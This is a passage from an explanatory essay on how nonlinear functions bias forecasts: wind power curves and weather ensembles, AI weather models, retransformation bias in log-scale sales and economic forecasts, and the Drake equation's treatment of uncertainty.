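|---|---|
| Power curve at the average wind speed | 68.83 |
| Forest with super-turbine power, average speed and spread | 51.21 |
| Forest with separately converted power and spread | 51.15 |
| Forest with super-turbine power and each turbine's wind speed | 50.41 |
| Forest with each turbine's wind speed and its variation within ten minutes | 44.27 |

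The best version cut the error by 36%. Little of this seems to have come from accounting for the differences between turbines, because the forests in the second and third rows had almost equal errors even though only one received power that included those differences. Most of the improvement probably came from learning how these particular turbines respond to the wind speeds their gauges record.

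The last row may include another kind of Jensen effect. A ten-minute average hides gusts and lulls, which can make a turbine produce a different amount of power than it would in steady wind at the same average speed. But gustiness also affects turbines in other ways, and the experiment does not separate these effects. McCandless and Haupt split the records into training and test data at random. Neighbouring ten-minute periods resemble each other, so the forest may do somewhat worse on a new season than on the test data.

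### From many turbines to many possible futures

The wind speeds in these experiments vary between turbines at one moment, while a forecast's spread covers the possible future speeds at one place. The same arithmetic applies to both, and they can be combined. Suppose the forecast for a farm is 11 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and the speeds at individual turbines vary around the farm's average with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. If the two variations are independent, their variances add to 5 m²/s², and the simple curve gives an expected output of 1,495 kW per turbine, which is 188 kW below the plug-in prediction.

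Differences between turbines bias the estimated power of a large farm in every hour with similar wind. Forecast uncertainty also causes a bias, but only one of the possible wind speeds occurs each time, so this bias appears only in the average over many forecasts.

Modellers of national wind power often account for the spread between turbines by averaging the power curve over a normal distribution, just as a price forecaster can average a supply curve over load errors. According to *Which wind and solar modelling choices matter?* (2026), they usually choose the amount of smoothing that best reproduces past national output. The smoothed curve then also compensates for biased wind data, turbines under repair and differences between turbine types, so a good fit does not show that the modeller has measured the Jensen gap correctly. If the wind data later improve, the old smoothing will still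 correct for their earlier bias.

### Converting each member of an ensemble

Weather ensembles make the correction simple to calculate. The forecaster converts each member's wind speed to power and averages the results. A 2008 memorandum from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), *Wind power density forecasting using ensemble predictions and time series models*, describes this method for five British wind farms. It uses the converted members as a predictive distribution of power and their mean as the point forecast.

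Casciaro, Ferrari and colleagues (2021), in *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS)*, compared this method with converting the ensemble mean to power. They used ECMWF's 51-member ensemble at 69 Italian weather stations and assumed a 2 MW turbine at each. They were surprised to find "only very minor variations" between the two methods.

Their error measures may explain part of this result. They judged average power forecasts by mean absolute error and correlation with the outcome. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so with a symmetric wind forecast on the rising part of the power curve, the plug-in prediction is the best forecast by this measure, however large the Jensen gap is. Correlation does not change when every forecast is too high by the same amount or the same percentage. Comparing average errors at low and high wind speeds would have been a better test.

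Converting each member also helps only if the power curve is right. *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (2025) found that the Belgian weather service's power forecasts for offshore farms were too high, probably because they ignored wakes, the slower air behind each turbine. In Bruninx and colleagues' tests on all nine Belgian offshore farms, adding a wake model to the power curve cut the mean absolute error from 16.9% to 11.9% of capacity. Averaging over an ensemble would not remove this kind of error. *Weibull-Stationary Stochastic Differential Equations for Conditional Long-Horizon Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) converts simulated wind speeds to power with a fitted curve, and warns that its power ranges don't account for errors in that curve or for curtailment, when operators deliberately reduce output.

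### Correcting the weather, the power or both

An ensemble that is too narrow corrects only part of the bias. Suppose the forecast is 11 m/s and the true standard deviation is 2 m/s, but the ensemble's is 1 m/s. On the simple curve, averaging the members' power values lowers the prediction from 1,683 to 1,629 kW. The correct value is 1,520 kW, so this removes only a third of the bias.

Raw ensembles usually are too narrow at a particular site, and often biased as well, as *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) notes. The standard remedy is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which replaces the ensemble with a smooth distribution, such as a normal distribution cut off at zero. In a common version, its two parameters are

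μ = a + b·(ensemble mean) and σ² = c + d·(ensemble variance).

The forecaster chooses a, b, c and d to give the best score on recent forecasts. A positive c keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow on days when the members agree. Baran and Baran (2021), in *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation*, applied a version of this method to an 11-member ensemble at three Hungarian wind farms. It improved the continuous ranked probability score for wind at turbine height by about 10%, compared with about 11% for a small neural network.

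Better wind forecasts do not guarantee better power forecasts. *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts* (Phipps, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) compares four options: no correction, correcting the weather ensemble, correcting the power ensemble after conversion, and correcting both. The comparison covers two simulated German wind farms and the total wind output of two Swedish price zones. The table shows the scores in megawatts (lower is better) for forecasts 12 hours ahead that use a random forest to convert weather to power.

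| Data | No correction | Weather only | Power only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated onshore farm | 5.34 | 4.53 | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| Simulated offshore farm | 23.80 | 23.22 | 22.15 | 22.43 |
| Swedish zone 3 | 67.74 | 76.50 | 55.96 | 54.27 |
| Swedish zone 4 | 50.67 | 46.51 | 44.60 | 43.95 |

Correcting the power was more reliable than correcting only the weather. Across all forecast horizons in zone 3, correcting the power improved the score by roughly 20% to 40%, while correcting only the weather made it about 10% worse. On the simulated onshore farm, the corrected weather variables were close to calibrated, but the power ensemble made from them was still too narrow.

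Phipps and colleagues suggest that correcting only the weather forecasts does not fix the errors of the conversion model. They trained that model on estimates of the actual weather rather than on forecasts, so, unlike the German price models, it had not already learned to offset the average gap. The final correction can remove several errors at once, including any Jensen gap that remains because the ensemble is narrow.

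The Swedish gains are still a poor measure of that gap. The output data include the effects of new turbines, and the conversion model was trained on data from 2015 to 2017 but was used to predict 2018 and 2019. Phipps and colleagues refitted a correction every day to the latest 40 days of data, so it could adjust for growing capacity, which is unrelated to the shape of the power curve.

### Forecasts from several weather services

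Bruninx and colleagues use "ensemble" differently, to mean single forecasts from five weather models run by different services. They trained tree-based models on data from 2021 to 2023 to predict the hourly output of the Belgian farms a day ahead, and tested them on data from 2024. Their best method generates a set of possible outputs for each hour, and they used the median of that set as the point forecast.

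With all five weather forecasts as inputs, the mean absolute error averaged 8.0% of capacity, 17% lower than with a typical single forecast and about 11% lower than with the best one, from ECMWF. Reanalysis data, which reconstruct past weather from observations and a weather model, gave an error of 7.6%, so combining the forecasts removed most of the disadvantage of not knowing the weather in advance.

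This is strong evidence for using several forecasts, but it provides little evidence about the Jensen gap. Combining forecasts partly cancels their individual errors, which improves the wind input itself. The trees were also trained directly on past forecasts and the output that followed, and Bruninx and colleagues scored medians by absolute error.

Their results do show why the shape of the distribution matters. Relative to the other methods, those that assumed a normal distribution of power did worst where the power curve is nearly flat. On a day with wind near the cut-in speed, one of them gave a range that included negative output. Near rated power, the problem is at the upper end of the range instead. With a forecast of 11 m/s and a spread of 2 m/s, wind one standard deviation below the forecast reduces output by 683 kW on the simple curve, while wind one standard deviation above it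 adds only 272 kW.

### Why AI weather forecasts can be too smooth

Developers train many AI weather models to produce a single forecast with the smallest possible average error. If they measure squared error, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* that such training rewards predicting the middle of the distribution, which makes the weather maps smoother than those from models that simulate the physics. Coarser grids and the design of some neural networks also smooth the maps.

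Suppose a front will arrive either before or after noon, with equal probability. The noon wind will be 14 m/s if the front has arrived and 6 m/s if it has not. A model with the lowest possible expected squared error predicts 10 m/s, a speed that will not occur. The simple power curve converts this to 1,383 kW, but the expected output is 1,061 kW. If the two speeds are instead 3 and 11 m/s, the model predicts 7 m/s and the curve gives 317 kW, but the expected output is 843 kW.

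A single run of a physics-based model would predict one of the two speeds. Its average squared error is larger because it sometimes gets the front wrong. But if it predicts strong and weak winds as often as they occur, the power calculated from its forecasts has the right average over many days. The smoother forecast can therefore have a lower squared error for wind speed and still give a more biased estimate of total energy.

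Smoothing can also lower the forecast wind speed before it enters the power curve. Weather models usually forecast wind as an eastward and a northward component, and the speed is a convex function of the two, the square root of the sum of their squares. If a 10 m/s wind will blow either due east or due north with equal probability, the average components are 5 and 5 m/s, which give a speed of 7.1 m/s. The simple curve then predicts 335 kW, although the turbine will produce 1,383 kW in either case.

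A forecaster can correct some of this afterwards. Trotta and colleagues put ECMWF's single AI forecast through the Australian weather service's existing correction system, which uses the forecast's recent errors to turn it into probabilities. At 569 weather stations, this improved the AI forecast about as much as it improved the physics-based ones. The forecaster can then put the resulting distribution through the power curve, although its uncertainty for a particular day is estimated from past errors.

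### Training a model to produce an ensemble

The other solution is to train the AI model to produce many different forecasts. ECMWF did this with AIFS-CRPS, the ensemble version of its AI model. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, describe it as a response to the smooth fields of single forecasts. Its developers trained it on the continuous ranked probability score, which for an outcome x can be written

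E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term penalises members that are far from the outcome. The second rewards members for differing from each other, so a model that gives every member the same middle value loses that reward. The best expected score comes from the true distribution.

Diffusion models such as GenCast turn random noise into a possible weather state step by step, and different noise gives a different ensemble member. GenCast's developers tested its use for wind power by converting each member's wind at 5,344 wind farms to power with an idealised curve and adding up the output by region. They calculated the "actual" power by putting estimates of the actual wind through the same curve, so the test checks the wind forecast and the averaging but not the curve. *Supporting renewable energy planning and operation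 with data-driven high-resolution ensemble weather forecast* (2025) compares its forecasts with measured turbine output at one wind farm and reports better results than existing methods. Its model produces 100 ten-day forecasts at 1 km resolution in under an hour on one graphics processor.

### Whether AI ensembles have the right spread

Forecasters usually check an ensemble's spread by dividing its average by the root mean square error of the ensemble mean. This spread–skill ratio should be close to 1, and a lower value means that the ensemble is too narrow. When the spread is small, the Jensen gap is proportional to the square of the spread, so an ensemble with a ratio of 0.85 captures only about 72% of the gap.

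Recent ensembles do fairly well on the regular grids where developers usually test their models. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports ratios near 1 for its own model, with somewhat too little spread between about one and eight days ahead. It reports mostly too much spread for GenCast. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports average ratios of 0.92 to 0.97 over the first ten days for its six main variables. *U-Cast* (2026) found its own ensemble too narrow for surface winds at short and medium range.

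The training method affects the spread of the ensemble. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared a diffusion model with one trained on the continuous ranked probability score. The diffusion model's ensemble was too narrow for many variables and forecast horizons, while the other model's ensemble came much closer to the right spread.

A turbine stands at one spot, however, and the results are worse at single locations. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared AIFS-CRPS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at 9,246 weather stations, using forecasts of wind 10 metres above the ground from July to November 2025. Both raw ensembles were much too narrow, especially AIFS-CRPS, and its overall score was about 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Both scored worse than a forecast made from each station's 50 most recent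 observations.

One likely reason for the AI model's disadvantage is its coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart instead of 9 km. After EMOS or quantile regression, the two ensembles were nearly equal, and both beat the forecast from recent observations at lead times of up to 11 days. For a wind forecaster, correcting the ensemble at the site mattered more than choosing between the AI and physics-based ensembles. Kocsis and Baran tested the first operational version of the AI ensemble, which ECMWF replaced in May 2026.

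Finer resolution has not removed the problem. *Vernier* (2026) describes a sub-kilometre model that learns local surface weather from observations. Its spread–skill ratio for wind speed was only about 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the training. The measured wind was weaker than in all 64 ensemble members in 11.6% of cases, compared with the 1.5% expected from a calibrated ensemble. Putting such an ensemble through a power curve would overpredict power in many calm hours, and widening the ensemble equally in both directions would not fix that.

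An ensemble can also have the right spread at each site but the wrong spread for a region. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) made ensembles by randomly altering the internal parameters of single-forecast AI models. Ten days ahead, their ratios were between 0.94 and 1.11 at individual grid points, but three of the four had ratios from 1.6 to 3.2 for the average over the whole map. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (Howard and Barnes, 2026) found a related problem in an AI ensemble for sea level, which predicted each of eight coastal stations well but predicted poorly how they vary together. For wind power, this kind of error distorts the probability that many farms all produce little at once, and therefore any electricity price calculated from their total output. It does not bias the expected total, which is the sum of the farms' expected outputs.

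## Forecasts made in logarithms

Many forecasters introduce a nonlinear function themselves by predicting the logarithm of a quantity and then applying the exponential function to get back to units or euros. The exponential function is convex, so a log forecast that is right on average becomes a forecast of sales or prices that is too low on average. Statisticians call this retransformation bias.

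Forecasters still use logs because they suit data such as sales. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) describes models that predict daily sales of Amazon's devices. Sales are usually modest, but popular items sell far more on days such as Black Friday. A model that minimises squared error on raw sales therefore fits mainly to a few extreme days, and such models did worse in More's tests. In logs, a doubling counts the same for a slow seller as for a popular item, the errors look closer to normal, and the forecast can't be negative when converted back to sales. Economists also like logs because a small change in the log is approximately a growth rate.

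Taking logs can also make forecasts worse. Lütkepohl and Xu (2009), in *The Role of the Log Transformation in Forecasting Economic Variables*, found that taking logs helps when it evens out the size of a series' fluctuations over time. In some tests on Belgian GDP, log forecasts had less than a tenth of the mean squared error of forecasts from the original series, but for British consumption they could have more than five times as much. Mayr and Ulbricht (2007), in *Log versus level in VAR forecasting*, evaluated about 16 million macroeconomic forecasts and judged routine use of logs "at best harmless" on average. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, found that taking logs indiscriminately raised the average error by 12% on simulated series.

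### From the median to the mean

Suppose the log of sales will be m + σz, where z is a standard normal variable. The exponential function is increasing, so the converted forecast exp(m) is the median of sales. Expected sales are exp(m) times the average of exp(σz). Completing the square, as for the exponential supply curve, gives

expected sales = exp(m)·exp(σ²/2).

Granger and Newbold, in *Forecasting Transformed Series* (1976), developed a general method for transformations of normally distributed series. Applying it to logs gives this factor. They called the uncorrected forecast exp(m) "naive".

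| σ of the log error | Mean divided by median | Shortfall of the naive forecast | Chance of exceeding the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 1.032 | 3% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1.133 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 1.649 | 39% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 3.080 | 68% | 23% |

When σ is 0.5, about two-thirds of outcomes lie between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median, a spread that is not unusual for the sales of a single product. The mean is then 13% above the median, and it rises to 65% above when σ is 1.

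### Longer horizons and larger totals

Forecast errors in logs often accumulate. Suppose a log price follows a random walk whose monthly errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After h months, the error variance is 0.01h, and the expected price is exp(0.005h) times the exponential of the log forecast.

If the log price instead tends to return to a long-run average, old errors fade. When 90% of the distance from that average remains each month, the variance after h months is

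0.01·(1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … + 0.9^(2(h−1))),

which levels off at 0.053.

| Months ahead | Factor, random walk | Factor, price that returns to average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 12 | 1.062 | 1.025 |
| 60 | 1.350 | 1.027 |
| 120 | 1.822 | 1.027 |

The correction is negligible one month ahead in both cases. Ten years ahead, it nearly doubles the forecast for the random walk.

Adding up many products makes the bias easier to see. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products, each with a median of 100 units and a σ of 1. The naive forecasts add up to 100,000 units, but expected sales are about 165,000. For any one product, the naive forecast is too high half the time. If the products' errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of only about 6,800 units, so the forecast of 100,000 is almost certain to be too low. Medians generally don't add up to the median of the total, although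 they do if all the errors move together, because every product then sells the same multiple of its median.

The bias also distorts comparisons between products. If two products each have median sales of 100, but σ is 0.5 for one and 1 for the other, the naive forecast is 100 for both, while expected sales are 113 and 165.

### Three ways to correct the forecast

The normal-theory correction estimates σ² from the model's residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted logs, and multiplies the naive forecast by exp(σ²/2). Duan (1983), in *Smearing Estimate*, proposed a factor that does not assume normal errors. The forecaster exponentiates each residual, averages the results and multiplies the naive forecast by that average. For residuals of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the smearing factor is

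(0.607 + 1 + 1.649)/3 = 1.085.

The variance of these residuals is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.167, so the normal formula gives exp(0.083) = 1.087. Many programs divide by 2 instead of 3 when estimating the variance, which raises the normal factor to 1.133. With so few residuals, the choice of divisor changes the factor more than the choice of method does.

The two methods differ more when the errors are lopsided. Residuals of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 give a smearing factor of 1.58. Reversing the signs lowers it to 1.29. The normal factor is 1.45 in both cases, because it depends only on the squares of the residuals. Duan calls smearing a "low-premium insurance policy" against wrong assumptions about the distribution, since it usually loses little accuracy when the errors are normal.

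Direct simulation is the third method. The forecaster draws many log errors, adds each to the log forecast, exponentiates the sums and averages the results. If the draws come from the residuals, this average reproduces the smearing factor for a forecast one step ahead. For a random walk two steps ahead, the three residuals above form nine equally likely pairs. Exponentiating the sum of each pair and averaging the results gives 1.177, the square of 1.085. Simulation takes more computing, but it also gives the distribution of a total or any other function of the forecasts.

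A single correction factor works for all forecasts only if their errors have the same distribution. Suppose half of a shop's products have a σ of 0.5 and half have a σ of 1. Smearing over all residuals gives a factor of about 1.39, which is 23% too high for the steadier products and 16% too low for the others. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) points out that more data won't fix this. The remedy is to estimate a factor that varies with the inputs.

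The same problem affects estimates of how a total responds to a change. Munroe, Newton and Shah (2026), in *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias*, consider two taxpayers with incomes of $1,000 and $10,000. A 1% rise in the share of income they keep after tax raises the first income by 0.3% and the second by 0.1%. A regression in logs estimates the average response, 0.2%, but total income rises by only about 0.12%, because the larger income responds less. Using a method that corrects for this, they re-estimated 50 published results from leading economics journals. In 19 cases the new estimate differed significantly from the original, typically by 65% of the original's value.

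### Evidence from sales forecasts

More found that Amazon's log models of every type, from linear regression to neural networks, forecast too low. For one device type in one region, the normal factor was 1.29 for a linear model and 1.07 for a tree-based one. The smearing factors were almost the same, 1.27 and 1.07, because the residuals were close to normal.

Smearing removed only about half of the bias, even on the data used to fit the models. Because items with high sales needed a larger correction, More grouped the forecasts by size. The new correction factor for each group was its average actual sales divided by its average naive forecast.

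| Predicted log of sales | Factor, linear model | Factor, tree model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.50 | 1.02 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| 4 to 6 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| 6 to 8 | 2.11 | 1.35 |
| 8 or more | 2.53 | 1.69 |

These factors probably correct more than retransformation bias. If normal errors alone caused the tree model's factor of 1.69, σ would be about 1.0 in that group, compared with about 0.37 for the model as a whole. Large sellers may be that much harder to predict, but the model may also predict the logs of their sales too low. A factor based on actual sales corrects both biases without showing how large each one is.

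On later data for a different region, the grouped factors cut the tree model's bias 12 weeks ahead by almost 90% and its average percentage error from 39% to 25%. But the linear model with factors of up to 2.53 already forecast too much 24 weeks ahead, and correcting it more than tripled its percentage error. More suggests that some groups contained too little data to estimate their factors well.

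The smearing factor can also be too small if its residuals come from the data used to fit the model, because a flexible model can fit those data closely and still make large errors on new data. *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* (2026), which predicts insurance claims with neural networks, therefore calculates the factor on separate validation data.

Smearing has a clear advantage when errors are far from normal. *TranSUN* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared corrections on a public dataset. The first column of results shows the gap between the actual and predicted totals as a percentage of the predicted total, and the second shows a scaled RMSE.

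| Correction | Error in the total | Scaled RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 0.619 |
| Normal factor | 12.6% | 0.572 |
| Smearing | 1.8% | 0.562 |
| Factor learned by the model | 1.2% | 0.563 |

The last row shows their own method, in which a neural network learns to predict the ratio of the actual value to the naive forecast. Multiplying the naive forecast by the predicted ratio, which can differ from case to case, gives the expected value. Training the network on the inverse ratio and then dividing the naive forecast by the prediction left an error of 12.9%, because the average of a reciprocal is not the reciprocal of the average.

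Yu and colleagues also tested their method on recommendations in the Taobao shopping app. In a one-week trial, it raised the value of goods sold by 1.02% compared with an uncorrected log model. A single correction factor for all products would not change their ranking, so the gain probably came from factors that differed between products.

Forecasters can also avoid the conversion by fitting the mean directly, with an error measure that suits skewed data. One such measure is Tweedie loss, which comes from a family of distributions often used for insurance claims and rainfall. Amazon's existing correction instead keeps the log model and gives days with high sales more weight when fitting it. In More's tests, Tweedie loss did about as well as that correction in many regions and better in a few.

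### Evidence from economic and financial series

Economists have found much smaller gains. Lütkepohl and Xu compared naive and corrected forecasts in 10,000 simulations and on stock indices, GDP and consumption. The mean squared errors were nearly always within 10% of each other, and in the simulations the corrected forecasts were usually very slightly worse.

The correction could make little difference in those simulations. With a variance of 0.001 per step, one of the larger values used, the correction factor for a random walk four steps ahead is only 1.002. RMSE is also insensitive to this bias. With normal log errors, the naive forecast's RMSE exceeds that of the true mean by only 2.4% when σ is 0.5 and 4.4% when σ is 1, although the naive forecast is 12% and 39% too low. The random errors in individual forecasts are large enough to hide the bias, but it becomes important when someone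 adds up many forecasts.

Over a short test period, bias correction can appear to help or harm forecasts. Haywood (2000), in *On log-transformations, vector autoregressions and empirical evidence*, re-examined a published claim that correction improved forecasts of US output and investment. Over 29 quarters from 1981, correction lowered the RMSE for output from 110.7 to 109.0 billion dollars. The model had failed to predict the 1981–82 recession, so its early forecasts were too high, while most of the later ones were too low. Correction always raises a forecast, so it helped only in the later period. When Haywood started the forecasts in 1978, all 39 were too high, and any correction would have made every one worse. This undermines the original claim but isn't evidence against correction in general, because one run of forecasts from one starting date is weak evidence about the average over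 many runs.

Bårdsen and Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Levels of log Variables in Vector Autoregressions*, tested both methods on the same data, forecasting from many starting dates. The methods had similar errors at short horizons, and the naive forecasts generally did better at longer ones. Their 10,000 simulations gave much the same result, and they recommend leaving the forecasts uncorrected.

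Demetrescu, Golosnoy and Titova (2020), in *Bias corrections for exponentially transformed forecasts*, compared corrections in simulations with several error distributions and in a study of financial price volatility, and found that none was best in every case. They recommend the variance-based correction, either always or only when a preliminary test finds that shocks to the log series fade quickly. The second rule leaves the forecast uncorrected when shocks are very persistent, which is when the theoretical correction factor grows most with the horizon. This makes sense only if the factor is too hard to estimate in that case.

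The newest test is more favourable to smearing but still inconclusive. Appiah, Trindade and Rachev (2026), in *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, forecast the price variability of 21 stocks and funds over the next five trading days, on 1,715 dates from January 2020 to October 2026. They calculated each smearing factor from up to 504 earlier forecast errors, using only outcomes already known on the forecast date. They scored a forecast f of an outcome Y by

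Y/f + log f,

where lower is better. If a forecaster multiplies all past forecasts by c, the average score is lowest when c equals the average of Y/f, which is essentially the smearing factor. Smearing therefore has to improve the score on the past errors used to calculate it, and the test is whether it also does so on new data. It improved the average score for both a linear model and a tree-based model, with short and long training histories. For the one improvement they tested formally, the adjusted p-value was 0.085, so chance remains a plausible explanation. A linear model that predicted the variance directly did about as well as the best smeared forecast.

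### When correcting makes the forecast worse

Estimating the variance adds noise, especially for persistent series. Suppose the log of a series is a random walk with an error variance of 0.05 per quarter. Sixteen quarters ahead, the correction factor should be exp(0.4) = 1.49. A forecaster usually has to estimate how much of each quarter's level carries over to the next, which here is truly 1. An estimate of 1.05 makes the calculated error variance grow explosively and gives a factor of 2.50, while an estimate of 0.95 gives 1.23. The two estimates are equally far from 1, but their factors average 1.87 rather than 1.49. This is another Jensen gap, because the factor is a convex function of the estimate.

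The normal formula can also be worse than no correction when the errors are not normal. Suppose a product sells 5% more than the naive forecast on 99 days out of 100, but is out of stock for most of the remaining day and sells less than 1% of the forecast. The log residuals are 0.05 on each of the 99 days and −4.95 on the last, so they average zero. Average sales are 4% above the naive forecast. But the one bad day accounts for most of the variance, so the normal formula multiplies the naive forecast by 1.13, which is about 9% too high. *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (2026) replaces the normal factor with smearing because outliers inflate the variance of the logs, which scales up every estimate.

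Smearing handles that example correctly, but it fails when large positive errors are too common. Analysts often model errors with many outliers using a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. The exponential function grows faster than any power. If the log errors follow a Student-t distribution, the expected outcome is therefore infinite for any number of degrees of freedom, although the median is still exp(m).

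A smearing factor is nevertheless always finite, because it averages a finite number of exponentiated residuals, so the problem doesn't show up in the calculation. Suppose the log errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5. A residual above 7 occurs about once in 2,500 observations. If one occurs in a sample of 1,000, it adds at least 1.1 to the factor. More data doesn't stabilize the factor, because larger residuals keep appearing.

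Real sales can't be infinite, since customers and stock are limited. A forecaster can cap sales in the simulation, but the mean may then depend heavily on the cap, which the data provide little information about. If trying different caps changes the mean too much for it to be useful, the median and other quantiles are safer to report.

### When to leave the median alone

Exponentiating the forecast from a log model with symmetric errors gives the median price, so no correction is needed for someone who wants a typical price for one house. But a city estimating the total value of its housing needs the mean.

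The error measure matters too, because the median forecast minimizes expected mean absolute error (MAE). In *Fair Property Tax* (2026), some versions of a valuation model had a lower MAE than the comparison model when neither was corrected, but after smearing their MAE was 1.0% to 2.3% higher than the comparison model's.

Some decisions need a different quantile instead of the median or mean. If running out of a product costs a shop three times as much per unit as having stock left over, it should order the 0.75 quantile of demand. With normal log errors and a σ of 1, that quantile is 1.96 times the median, which is more than the mean. The shop can get it by exponentiating the 0.75 quantile of the log forecast, without any correction.

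## Chains of multiplied probabilities: the Drake equation and AI risk

The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so multiplying many uncertain factors skews the result, much as exponentiating a log forecast does, and the mean can be far above the median. People use such products to estimate things they have never observed, such as the number of civilisations in the galaxy or the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

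In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from putting point estimates into such a product. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the puzzle in 1950 by asking his colleagues, "Where are they?"

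### Nine factors and an empty galaxy

The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" has nine unknown factors, which multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. The mean of each factor is 0.1, so the point estimates multiply to one in a billion, which implies 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

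Let N be the expected number of civilisations for particular values of the nine factors, and let n be the number of stars. Each star has a probability of N/n of producing a civilisation, so the chance that none of them does is

(1 − N/n)ⁿ ≈ exp(−N).

When the expected number of civilisations, N, is 100, the probability of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the absence of other civilisations looks like a paradox. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random many times instead of using point estimates, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases.

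The point estimates give the right expected number of civilisations, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. N therefore still averages 100 over all the draws. The mistake is to put that average into exp(−N), which is convex. If N were equally likely to be 0 or 200, its mean would also be 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy would be 50%.

In the nine-factor example, N ranges from 0 to 51,200. Its mean is 100, but its median is only about 9, and it exceeds the mean in about 18% of cases. In about 25% of cases N is below 1, and in those cases the chance of an empty galaxy is at least 37%.

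The median is so low because a small factor can reduce the product by more than a large one can raise it. Compared with a factor of 0.1, a factor of 0.2 doubles the product, while a factor of 0.01 cuts it by 90%. The geometric mean of each factor, which is the exponential of its average logarithm, is 0.074, or 26% below its ordinary mean. Over nine factors this shortfall compounds to 94%, so the geometric mean of N is about 6.

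The second-order formula doesn't work here. The variance of N is about 123,000, so the formula puts the chance of an empty galaxy at about 2 × 10⁻³⁹. That is tens of thousands of times the plug-in prediction but still far below 21%. The formula uses the curvature at N = 100, where the curve is almost flat, but nearly all of the gap comes from values of N close to zero.

### The Drake equation with published estimates

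Astronomers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

N = R\* · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L.

R\* is the number of stars formed each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets on which life starts, f_i is the fraction of those that develop intelligent life, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

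The published estimates of N that Sandberg and colleagues collected range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. Almost all of these estimates use a single number for each factor. To represent the uncertainty in this literature, Sandberg and colleagues many times picked one published estimate of each factor at random and multiplied the seven numbers.

The resulting values of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below 1. The chance of an empty galaxy was within about one percentage point of that 30%. Putting the median into exp(−N) again gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Both figures correctly summarize the same distribution, since 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ is the median chance of an empty galaxy and 30% is roughly the mean chance. The mean chance is the right measure of how surprising an empty galaxy would be.

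The 30% does not depend only on a few very low published estimates, since Sandberg and colleagues got an interval of 27% to 52% when they resampled the literature. Their estimate of the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe is less stable, at 10% with an interval of 0.2% to 20%.

The method also treats the seven factors as independent, which the literature gives some reason to doubt. Sandberg and colleagues mention a common complaint that published results depend on the author's optimism. If optimists choose high values for several factors at once, mixing factors from different authors removes that correlation.

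### Ranges wider than the published estimates

Sandberg and colleagues think that the published estimates still understate the uncertainty, especially about how easily life starts. In their main model they chose a distribution for each factor themselves. Most are uniform in logarithms, so each tenfold range is equally likely:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
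| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction with life that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of civilisations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years that a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

They used a log-normal distribution for the average number of times life would start on a habitable planet, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They made it this wide because life may have needed a large molecular structure to form by chance. The probability of that falls exponentially with the size of the structure, so moderate uncertainty about the size becomes enormous uncertainty about the rate.

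The simulated mean of N was 27 million, nearly the same as the product of the seven factors' means, but the median was 0.32. N was below 1 in 52% of cases and below 10⁻¹⁰ in 38%. Sandberg and colleagues treat values below 10⁻¹⁰ as meaning that we are alone in the observable universe.

The mean comes almost entirely from a small share of cases with vast numbers of civilisations, so mild evidence can change it drastically. If astronomers could be sure that there is no other civilisation within 18 parsecs (about 59 light-years), the mean would fall from 27 million to 78,000, while the probability that N is below 1 would rise only from 52% to 57%.

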